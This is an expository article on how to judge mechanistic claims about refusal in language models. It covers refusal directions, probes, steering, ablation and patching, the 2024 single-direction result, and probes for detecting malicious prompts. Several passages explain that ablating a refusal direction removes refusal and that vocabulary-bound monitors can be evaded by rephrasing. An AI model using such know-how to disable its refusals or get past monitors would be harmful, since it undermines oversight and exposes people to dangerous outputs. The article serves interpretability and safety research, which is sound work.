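# Standards of evidence for mechanistic claims about refusal, jailbreaking and harmful intent in language models

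## Mechanistic claims about refusal and how they are made

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that turn one into a chat assistant train it further to decline certain requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. A jailbreak is a prompt, or some other manipulation, that gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Models also refuse some harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. This often happens because the request contains an alarming word, as when someone asks how to kill a process on a computer.

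Harmful intent is a property of the request, not the reply. A request has it when the person asking wants something that would hurt people. Researchers rarely know who is asking, so they label prompts in their datasets "harmful" by judging the text. Refusal and harmful intent usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts by reading the internal states of 12 models. Some of these were "abliterated" models, which are chat models with refusal disabled. A model can evidently stop refusing requests while its internal states still differ between those requests and harmless ones.

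A mechanistic claim is a statement that a particular part of a model's internal computation produces a behaviour. "This model refuses 95% of the prompts in a test set" is a claim about behaviour, which anyone can check from the model's outputs. "This model refuses because of activity along this direction in its internal state" is a mechanistic claim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that produces such claims, distinguishes two ways of working. Some researchers break a network into parts and then study what each part does. Others start from a human concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. Most work on refusal directions starts from the concept. Someone who looks for refusal in a network with billions of parameters will usually find something that correlates with it, so most of the work lies in showing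 that what they found does more than correlate with refusal.

One practical reason to care about mechanisms is monitoring. A classifier that reads a model's internal state can flag a dangerous request before the model writes anything. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that this adds only about 4 milliseconds to computation the model performs anyway. Some of the malicious-input detectors in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) follow a family of classifiers already in production for Gemini, Google's model. If such a monitor responds to vocabulary rather than harmful intent, a user who rephrases the request will get past it.

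Another reason to study the mechanisms of refusal is to predict failures. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a behavioural test can find a jailbreak without showing why the safeguard failed or which components were responsible. They add that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. This matters to a developer who wants to argue that a model is safe on prompts nobody has tried. It is doubtful how far knowledge of mechanisms helps here. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) holds that findings about refusal directions can suggest tests of whether a safeguard generalises but do not certify a model's overall safety. Barez and colleagues are more hopeful about the field, but they concede that even a mechanism with causal support does not automatically bring reliable control.

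### Activations, layers and directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. In large models the list runs to several thousand entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads them, computes an update and adds the update to what was there:

new list = old list + attention update + MLP update

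The attention update brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update transforms the list at each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the list, researchers treat the running total as a shared channel and call it the residual stream. An activation here is the content of that channel at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

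Individual numbers in the list tend to respond to several unrelated concepts at once, so researchers usually cannot treat entry 812, say, as standing for "weapon" alone. They look at directions instead. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space, a particular mixture of all the entries. The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that a concept corresponds to such a direction, so that the extent of an activation along it measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that all concepts work this way, from a weak version, that some do. They find good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one. Whether refusal works this way is an empirical question.

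### Four tools, with numbers

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an activation has two numbers and that a researcher has recorded it for four prompts.

| Prompt | Activation | Component along the direction | What remains after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (5, 3) | 5.8 | (0.36, −0.48) |
| Harmful B | (7, 1) | 6.2 | (2.04, −2.72) |
| Harmless C | (1, −2) | −0.4 | (1.32, −1.76) |
| Harmless D | (3, 0) | 2.4 | (1.08, −1.44) |

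The activations average (6, 2) on the harmful prompts and (2, −1) on the harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 3). A refusal direction is a difference of this kind, and computing it does not show that it affects the model's behavior. Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, **r** = (0.8, 0.6). The component of any activation along **r** is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. For prompt A, that is 4 + 1.8 = 5.8.

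A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label. The simplest probe here computes the activation's component along **r** and classifies a prompt as harmful if the result exceeds 3.5, the midpoint between the two groups' averages of 6.0 and 1.0. It classifies all four prompts correctly, so its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, is 1 (chance is 0.5). This establishes that the activations contain information distinguishing the two groups, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may not depend on it, and the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies harm in these particular prompts.

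Steering means adding a direction to the activation while the model runs. Adding the difference of averages to the activation for harmless prompt D gives (3, 0) + (4, 3) = (7, 3), which raises the component along **r** from 2.4 to 7.4. The researcher then lets the remaining layers run and checks whether the model refuses a request it would otherwise have answered. No real harmful prompt in the table scores above 6.2, so ordinary text may never produce an activation like the steered one, and odd behaviour there is weaker evidence about how the model normally works. Adding half the difference would bring the component to 4.9, between the harmless and the harmful prompts.

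Ablation goes the other way and removes something. To ablate a direction, one computes the activation's component along it and subtracts that much of the direction, leaving **h** − (**h**·**r**)**r**. For prompt A the component is 5.8, and 5.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.64, 3.48), so (0.36, −0.48) remains. Its component along **r** is zero. If the model stops refusing after this, refusal depended on that direction, at least on the prompts the researcher tried. (Researchers also ablate whole components, such as a neuron, by replacing their output with zero or with an average.)

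In the last column of the table, both groups average (1.2, −1.6) after ablation. Ablating the difference between two groups' averages always makes those averages equal. However, all four points now lie on one line, with the harmful prompts at its two ends and the harmless ones between them, so a classifier slightly more complex than a single threshold could still tell them apart. Ablating a direction removes one way of reading a concept, but the concept may survive in some other form.

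Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. A researcher might run the model on harmless prompt D and, partway through, swap its activation (3, 0) for the (7, 1) recorded on harmful prompt B. The component along **r** rises from 2.4 to 6.2, but the remainder changes too, from (1.08, −1.44) to (2.04, −2.72). A refusal after the swap shows that something at that layer and position influences refusal, but not whether it was **r** or another difference between B and D, such as topic or phrasing. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims, also notes that the effect of a patch can travel along dormant or parallel pathways, so a large effect does not establish that the model normally uses the pathway under study.

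These tools all need a direction or a location to work on, and a sparse autoencoder can supply candidates without the researcher choosing a concept first. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Training penalises the squared error between the original activation and the rebuilt one, and also the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. If the dictionary contained (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1), it could rebuild prompt A's activation as 5.8 of the first, 0.6 of the second and none of the third. A researcher then looks at which texts make a feature active and gives it a name such as "explosives". But a different dictionary, with an entry pointing straight at (5, 3), would rebuild the same activation from a single feature. Real autoencoders have a similar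 problem, since training the same one twice from different random starting points can yield different features. When steering along a feature changes behaviour, the feature has some causal relevance, as *Position* accepts, but its dictionary may still be only one of many possible ones.

### The 2024 claim

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., NeurIPS 2024) is the best-known application of these tools to refusal. It studied 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families. The models had to be open because the method requires reading and altering activations.

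The team ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, recorded the activations and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, as in the example above. Doing this at different places in the network gave many candidate directions. For each model, the team kept the candidate that performed best on another small set of prompts, then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. They scored the replies to the harmful instructions by checking for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology followed by "I cannot", and separately by using a classifier to judge whether each reply contained unsafe content.

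The paper reports that ablating the direction while the model processed harmful instructions sharply reduced refusal, and that adding it while the model processed harmless instructions induced refusal. Both effects appeared in all 13 models, though each model had its own direction.

The published wording is stronger than that summary. The abstract states that "refusal is mediated by a one-dimensional subspace", meaning a single line through the space of activations. It also states that, for each model, removing this direction from the activations "prevents it from refusing harmful instructions", while adding it makes the model refuse even harmless ones. The team measured rates over test sets, so "prevents" means a large drop in refusal on the harmful instructions they tried.

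"Mediated" and "single" are stronger terms. The first finding is standardly described as showing that the direction is necessary for refusal. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. With invented numbers, if a model refused 90 of 100 harmful prompts before ablation and 9 after, the score would be 1 − 9/90 = 0.9. The second finding does not establish that the direction is sufficient as their survey defines it, which would require replacing everything outside the direction with reference values and checking whether the behaviour persists. Arditi and colleagues instead added the direction to a model that was otherwise running normally, so the rest of the model could help produce the refusal. Their result shows that the direction can trigger refusal, but not that it is the whole process.

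The experiments by Arditi and colleagues show that intervening on one direction is enough to greatly increase or reduce refusal, but not that it is the only direction that can. Barez and colleagues use this case to argue that finding a direction that steers refusal does not imply that it uniquely or exhaustively captures how a model represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues presented their paper as proof that such a direction exists, said their method of extracting it was probably not optimal, and left open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger, or something without a convenient name.

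*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper as one example of researchers reporting purely correlational evidence in causal language. This seems too harsh for the main result, because ablation and addition are interventions. The worked example on refusal that Joshi and colleagues give later is a better guide. They argue that this kind of experiment supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but does not support calling the result *the* refusal mechanism or expecting it to hold for new jailbreaks.

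The claim is a starting point from 2024, and later work has complicated it. For instance, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Hawasly and Boughorbel, 2026) reports geometrically distinct directions across eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance. The claim is still the most useful test case because it is simple, covers many models and is specific enough to be shown wrong.

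### Six proposed requirements

Several groups have since proposed standards that a mechanistic claim should meet before anyone relies on it. Their lists differ, but most of the items fall under six requirements.

1. The claim should hold on a held-out distribution, a source of prompts that played no part in finding or tuning the mechanism, which *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) would require of every confirmed claim and which *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) puts into practice by leaving out whole datasets.
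2. Researchers should use matched controls, which share wording, topic and format with the test prompts and differ only in the property under study, so that alarming vocabulary cannot pass for harmful intent.
3. They should intervene on the original model, even if they found the explanation on a replacement model, a more readable approximation built from learned features.
4. They should compare the result with simple baselines, among which Barez and colleagues count random directions, individual neurons and ordinary probes.
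5. They should measure more than one outcome, since a drop in refusal phrases can mean that the model complied or that it produced nonsense.
6. They should report failed cases, null results and uncertainty alongside the examples that worked.

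## What each kind of evidence can support

The six requirements all apply the rule that a claim may be no stronger than the evidence behind it. Researchers break this rule easily because the field's everyday vocabulary is causal. Anyone who writes that a component "controls" or "encodes" refusal is making a causal claim, whatever experiment they ran. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers grade their method and their claim on the same scale. If the claim ranks higher, they should run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording.

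The scale comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Questions on higher rungs need stronger evidence, and evidence from a lower rung cannot settle a question on a higher one.

### The three levels, applied to refusal

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the levels. Let x be a prompt, h the model's internal state at a chosen layer, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

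For an association, the researcher only observes. The question is whether h helps to predict refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

Suppose a model refuses 50% of the prompts in a test set, but 95% of those that score high on a probe of one layer. This association supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. For instance, an earlier layer might respond to the topic of weapons, and that response might separately cause both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects.

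For an intervention, the researcher sets h to a chosen value, h̃, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Pearl writes this as "do", to distinguish it from picking out the prompts where h happened to have that value. The comparison is between the refusal rate with the intervention and the refusal rate without it:

p(y | do(h := h̃)) compared with p(y)

Steering, ablation and activation patching are all interventions. A difference in refusal between runs with and without the intervention shows only that intervening at that point changes refusal under the tested conditions.

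A counterfactual concerns one run that has already happened. Suppose a jailbreak prompt x₀ produced the state h₀, and the model complied. The question is which state h̃ would have made the model refuse that same prompt.

find h̃ such that y(x₀), with h replaced by h̃, equals 1

An average refusal rate cannot show which individual outcomes an intervention changed. An intervention that turned 20 refusals into compliance and 20 other replies into refusals would change 40 outcomes but leave the rate the same. Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: infer the background conditions of the observed run, change the variable of interest, then work out the new outcome under the same background conditions. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary patching performs only the second step, so most "counterfactual" claims in the field are claims about interventions. Even a true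 counterfactual covers only the run in question, and extending it to other prompts requires a model of how the relevant variables interact.

This part of the argument is less secure than the rest, because a neural network that always picks its most probable next token has few hidden background conditions. The same prompt and weights give the same reply. Arditi and colleagues generated their replies this way. Rerunning the prompt with one activation changed then shows directly what would have happened in that run. Joshi and colleagues list when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide as an open question. The counterfactual level matters most when the variable is a concept rather than a list of numbers. Answering "Would the model have refused if it had judged this request harmful?" requires a theory of how that judgement relates to the activations, which reruns alone can't supply.

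### Decodability, sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness

Within these levels, researchers often confuse four properties of a component. A concept is *decodable* from a component if a classifier can predict it from the component's activations. The component is *sufficient* if setting it to a suitable value changes the behaviour, which is a weaker requirement than the test described earlier from the survey by Barez and colleagues. It is *necessary* if the behaviour on a given prompt would not have occurred without it. It is *unique* if no other component has the same standing, not counting redescriptions of the same one.

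An imaginary model with two parallel routes to refusal shows how the four kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. It has a left detector and a right detector, and both turn on for harmful requests. Either one can switch on a gate, which switches on a writer that produces the refusal. The model also has a bystander, which turns on for harmful requests but sends its signal nowhere.

| Component | Predicts refusal | Switching it on causes refusal | Removing it stops refusal | Only component that passes every test |
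|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | yes | no | no | no |
| Left detector | yes | yes | no | no |
| Gate | yes | yes | yes | no |

A probe on the bystander would score perfectly even though the model doesn't use the bystander, so decodability does not imply sufficiency. Switching on the left detector during a harmless request causes a refusal, but removing it during a harmful request changes nothing, because the right detector still activates the gate. Sufficiency therefore does not imply necessity, and a researcher who only ran ablations would wrongly conclude that the left detector is irrelevant. The gate and the writer are each both sufficient and necessary, so necessity does not imply uniqueness. Two laboratories could run sound experiments, one on the gate and the other on the writer, and each could claim to have found "the refusal mechanism".

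A component can also be necessary for refusal without being sufficient for it. Destroying the component that lets a model read English will stop it from refusing, but that doesn't make the component a refusal mechanism.

Directions have the same problem even when there is only one route. In the earlier worked example, the harmful prompts had activations (5, 3) and (7, 1), and the harmless ones had (1, −2) and (3, 0). Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the first number exceeds 4 and ignore the second. Ablating the difference-of-averages direction (0.8, 0.6) lowers the first numbers of the harmful prompts to 0.36 and 2.04, so the model stops refusing them. Adding (4, 3) to the activations of the harmless prompts raises their first numbers to 5 and 7, so the model starts refusing them. The direction passes both tests, but so does (1, 0), the direction the later layers actually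 use, which is 37 degrees away.

Steering alone leaves a much wider range of rivals. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) starts from the approximation that adding a small vector v to an activation changes the model's output by Jv, where the matrix J gives the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. If a vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. In the example above, adding (4, −5) works exactly as well as adding (4, 3), though the two vectors are almost at right angles.

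The experiments testing this idea used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and five traits such as formality and sentiment, but not refusal. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. This is weaker support than it looks because the random vectors had length one, which is a small change if the steering vector is much longer. A second test compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed about 123 degrees apart but had similar effects. That could mean that many different vectors steer sentiment, but the result would be the same if neither vector steered it much.

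Ablation can rule out some candidate directions. In the two-number example, removing the component along (4, −5) leaves the harmful prompts with first numbers of about 4.5 and 4.8, and the model still refuses them. A direction that passes both the ablation and steering tests, as the one found by Arditi and colleagues did, therefore has fewer alternatives than a direction known only from steering, though it may still have some, as (1, 0) shows.

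### How often the wording outruns the method

To see how common the mismatch is, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers dated 2021 to 2026. They graded both the method behind each claim and the claim's wording from 1 to 3. Probing received a 1, ablation, patching and steering a 2, and a small number of more demanding procedures, such as tests of necessity, a 3. For wording, "correlates with" and "is decodable from" received a 1, "mediates" and "is sufficient for" a 2, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" a 3. If the claim scored higher than the method, the difference counted as a gap. A patching experiment described as finding "the circuit" has a gap of one, and a probe described as showing what a model "encodes" has a gap of two.

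After excluding one claim that turned out to be conceptual, 185 remained. Of these, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one and 23 had a gap of two, so 53.5% had a gap (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The rate was 53.3% for claims in abstracts and 52.9% for claims elsewhere, so shortage of space does not explain the pattern. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%.

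Joshi and colleagues say only that about half of the claims *can* be read as stronger than the method supports. They attribute the gap to the lack of a shared vocabulary and ask readers not to cite the figure as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

The exact figure deserves little weight. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, first graded the claims under human supervision. Of 43 claims checked against the source papers, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared. The team then had seven language models, including Opus 4.5, grade all 186 claims again from the same instructions. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% of claims, almost 12 points below its earlier result.

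Agreement on the wording grades was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance. All seven models gave the same wording grade to only about a third of the claims. Even where they agreed, the reason may be shared habits, since they probably trained on much of the same literature.

The coding rules matter as much as the graders. The team instructed the models to ignore hedges, so "may encode" scored the same as "encodes". When the team reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell to 47.0%. The grading instructions put "encodes" at the top level, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. A probing paper that uses the word therefore has the largest possible gap under the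 instructions and none under the checklist. Probing described as "encoding" is the standard example of a two-level gap, so the category that looks most serious depends most on how this disputed verb is classified.

### Validation is not identification

An author can close a gap in wording by changing a verb, but Lin and Liu, in *Position*, raise a problem that better verbs would not solve. They borrow the idea of identification from econometrics, where data identify a causal effect if, together with stated assumptions, they leave only one possible answer. For example, comparing graduates' wages with other people's wages identifies the effect of a degree only if the graduates would have earned the same as the others without their degrees. Without that assumption, the wage gap is not an estimate of what a degree does, however precisely it is measured.

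In interpretability, the measurement might be the drop in refusals after an ablation, or a score for how well a circuit reproduces the full model. Lin and Liu call such quantities validation metrics and object when researchers treat them as enough to establish which mechanism is at work. For activation patching, they list three assumptions that must also hold: the components under study account for every causal route to the behaviour, patching does not activate a dormant parallel route, and the chosen metric captures the behaviour of interest. They point to an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the supposedly correct direction changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect, so the excellent validation result did not single out the direction.

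Lin and Liu first audited 10 well-known papers to see whether they stated their identification assumptions, with one person doing the coding. None had a section on these assumptions, though six partly discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation metric as causal support, three did so with caveats, and two, both about how validation can fail, kept them separate.

A second audit used two human coders to review 30 papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on whether disagreements between the coders were resolved in the paper's favour or against it. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance. When a further coder graded the 30 papers, agreement with the adjudicated answers on that question was 0.08, barely better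 than guessing.

The second audit has a more basic weakness. Its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, but a section on assumptions would appear in the body of a paper. Its result of zero out of 30 is therefore close to what the procedure would produce whatever the papers contained. The audit of 10 is smaller, but it drew on the main text, so it is better evidence that such sections are missing. Lin and Liu chose those 10 papers deliberately and do not claim that they represent the field.

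Their remedy is a disclosure norm with five parts, which they would like conferences to add to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or a claim of association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what follows if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
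5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Testing the single-direction claim by both ablating and adding the direction would require assuming that ablation removes only what the direction carries about refusal, that addition puts the model in a state like the one a harmful prompt produces, and that the score measures refusal. Arditi and colleagues partly address the third assumption by scoring the replies in two ways.

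Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need a theory of causes. They answer that such work can avoid the norm of stating assumptions by dropping causal language. They also concede that a section listing assumptions could become boilerplate. That seems the more serious worry, because "we assume no parallel pathways" is easy to write and hard to test. In their own examples, later researchers found failures that the original authors had not anticipated. Nobody has yet shown that listing assumptions would have prompted them to look for these failures.

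### Four tests on attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether different kinds of evidence disagree in real models. He studied attention heads, the separate units within a layer that together produce its attention update. He used three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, and none involved refusal.

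Quirke ran four tests. For necessity, he set a head's output to zero and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. For decodability, he trained a simple classifier to read the task from the head's activation. For repair, he removed the head and then restored its own activation from the same prompt. For transfer, he moved the activation into a prompt that asked for a different computation and checked whether the model then performed the first one. He ran the full transfer test, with its controls, on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of task.

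Adding clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. Removing the five most important heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (a factor of about 6.5 in probability), compared with at most 0.486 nats on any other kind of task. A classifier could identify the task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. Someone could easily have stopped there and reported finding a head that carries the instruction to add times.

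Quirke then took the head's activation from a prompt about adding times and placed it in a matching prompt about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209. In the control, an activation from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. The log-probabilities of the wrong answers rose too. The activation therefore carried some general influence of the source prompt, not one specific to addition. Without the control, the first result would have looked like successful transfer.

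In a summary of representative cases, eight heads or sets of heads passed the repair test at prompt positions, but none transferred cleanly. Each had an effect that was near zero, in the wrong direction, or no larger than the control's.

A further experiment is closer to work on refusal directions because it used a difference between average activations. In Qwen, Quirke computed the direction that separates plus from minus inside expressions such as (a + b) × c. A classifier could easily identify the operation. But when he added the direction during generation, the model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 trials each way (plus to minus and minus to plus), which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. A second form of expression gave the same result. For the first form, however, the intervention barely disturbed the model in one of the two switches, so that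 half of the null result is weaker evidence.

The failures do not show that a transferable state is missing, because the method worked in only some of the cases where Quirke knew that one existed. Adding a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same vector could not override an explicit instruction. In a tiny model trained from scratch, the method worked for one of three random starting points and was inconclusive for the others. Each kind of task had only 25 items, and the statistics for the main transfer results are incomplete. The experiments do show that a component can pass three reasonable tests and still fail the fourth, at least for arithmetic-like tasks in models of this size.

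Adding a refusal direction to a harmless request resembles Quirke's transfer test, since the direction comes from one set of prompts and is applied to another. His clock-time case suggests comparing the direction with a vector of the same size taken from prompts that do not differ in harmfulness. If that vector also made the model refuse, the effect would not be specific to harm.

### What "mediated" asserts

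Much of the dispute over the single-direction claim is about the meaning of "mediates". In statistics, a mediator is a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. For example, exercise may lower blood pressure partly through weight loss, which makes weight loss a mediator even if there are other routes. In this sense, "refusal is mediated by a direction" means that harmful prompts affect the direction and the direction affects refusal, though other things may affect refusal too. The grading instructions in the pilot study classify "mediates" as an interventional claim, which matches the experiments that Arditi and colleagues ran. Joshi and colleagues are not wholly consistent, since elsewhere they treat "key mediator of the behaviour" as a counterfactual claim, but ordinary usage favours the weaker, interventional reading.

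Other wording in the 2024 paper is harder to defend. Arditi and colleagues write in their results that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Under the pilot study's rules, an intervention can support "sufficient", but "necessary" is one level stronger than an ablation can support. A lower refusal rate on 100 harmful instructions is an average effect under particular conditions.

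"Single" also has two readings. It can mean that one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off, or that only one such direction exists. The abstract supports the first, weaker reading, because it describes finding a direction with certain effects. The procedure supports nothing stronger, because selecting the best-performing candidate doesn't show that no other direction would work. One direction also doesn't imply one component. The team ablated the direction at every layer and position, which would remove the output of two parallel detectors at once if both wrote along it.

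*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes the stronger meaning, presenting the finding as proof that refusal "is mediated by the single direction". It then computes a separate direction for each layer by contrasting refused with non-refused prompts, whereas Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless prompts. "The single direction" thus refers to several different vectors. This one case is little evidence of how common the misreading is, but it is the kind of shift in meaning that Joshi and colleagues set out to measure.

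*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* gives a reason to think the stronger meaning may be false. The eleven directions it compares differ in geometry, yet steering along any of them produces a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Steering alone would therefore suggest a single direction, but several refusal components remained after ablation. The eleven categories include refusals for lack of ability or information, and the directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the directions for those other refusals. The narrower claim that one direction dominates refusals of harmful requests could therefore still be right.

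The 2024 experiments support the claim that each model has a refusal direction. To claim that it is the only one, researchers would have to search for others that pass the same tests and find none.

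## Testing on prompts that played no part in the discovery

A mechanistic experiment's result applies first to the prompts it used. A refusal direction computed from a few hundred prompts may partly reflect accidents of the sample, such as a phrase that happens to be common among the harmful prompts. Researchers therefore test on held-out prompts, but "held-out" can mean anything from a random fifth of the original dataset to messages that users send to a product a year later.

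Most of the evidence on how much it matters to test on new prompts comes from probes that detect malicious prompts, because a simple probe takes only minutes to retrain. A direction used for steering or ablation also needs testing on new prompts, since researchers compute it from a sample of prompts too.

### How far the test is from the discovery

| What researchers hold back | Example | What a good result supports |
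|---|---|---|
| New items from the same dataset | Find the direction on 80% of a benchmark, test it on the rest | The finding does not depend on those particular prompts |
| A whole dataset | Use 16 benchmarks, test on a 17th | It carries over to a new source, with its own authors and format |
| A whole attack family | Use only jailbreaks and hidden instructions, test on plain harmful requests | It carries over to a kind of attack absent from the discovery |
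| Real user traffic | Test on messages sent to a live product | It works on the mix of prompts the product received in that period |

Testing on real traffic mostly measures false alarms, because attacks are rare in it and nobody has labelled them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless prompts include real user messages with personal information removed, and the attack prompts come from security experts or automatic generation. Real traffic therefore supports part of the paper's claim about false alarms but not its claim about detection, which rests on constructed attacks.

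### Choosing settings on the test data

Holding prompts back achieves little if researchers then use them to make choices. Suppose a researcher tests probes on 20 layers using the same 100 held-out prompts, and every probe is useless, with a 50% chance of being right on each prompt. If the probes' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 59% by luck. It would be wrong to report that score as a held-out result, because the researcher used the test prompts to choose the layer.

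A probe's performance on new datasets can vary widely with the layer and token position it reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on datasets absent from training. On one dataset of malicious instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, accuracy was 63% at the final layer and 14% six layers earlier. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the probe caught 43% when it read the last token of the user's message and 65% when it read four tokens later. Reporting only the best setting for each dataset would overstate performance on new prompts, because nobody could have known in advance which setting to choose.

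Fomin used the final layer for the main Llama results, although another layer scored slightly higher. But for the comparison across models, Fomin chose the layer using scores on the left-out datasets. This inflates those scores slightly, so the true drop in performance on unfamiliar datasets is probably larger than the one reported below.

Kramár and colleagues were stricter about thresholds. They set each probe's threshold on validation prompts that differed in kind from the test prompts. For example, none of the harmless validation prompts involved coding, while all the ordinary harmless test prompts did. They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The version that did best on the test data often did much better there than the one they kept, so choosing on test data can make a probe look much better than it is.

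### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Researchers in other parts of machine learning already tested classifiers by leaving out one source of data at a time. Fomin applied this to 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" is broader here than harmful intent. It covers harmful requests and jailbreaks, but also attempts to extract a secret password and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document or email that an AI agent will read. Two datasets with the same setup became one, leaving 17. The procedure, called leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, then runs as follows:

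1. Run every prompt through the language model and record the activation at one layer and token position.
2. Set one dataset aside.
3. Train a probe on the other 16.
4. Use this probe to score every prompt in the dataset set aside.
5. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn.
6. Put all the scores together and compute one AUROC.

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts and splits them into five parts. For each part, it trains a probe on the other four and tests it on that part. Every dataset then has prompts in both the training and test sets.

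| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The loss is between about 0.08 and 0.17. Testing on the official test splits that some datasets provide would not have revealed it, because the Llama probe scored 0.997 on those splits.

One likely reason is that six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe can then classify these prompts correctly by recognising their source, without detecting anything malicious. Business emails from the Enron archive, for instance, are always harmless in this collection. A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from 89% of the time using Llama's raw activations and 97% of the time using sparse-autoencoder features,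 compared with about 6% by guessing. Single-class datasets are only part of the explanation, since accuracy on five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt was still 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out testing than under cross-validation.

Fomin does not claim to have found the cause. Removing the 14 autoencoder features that looked most like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered detection accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the activity that identifies the dataset therefore seems to overlap with the activity that identifies an attack. None of seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training, improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

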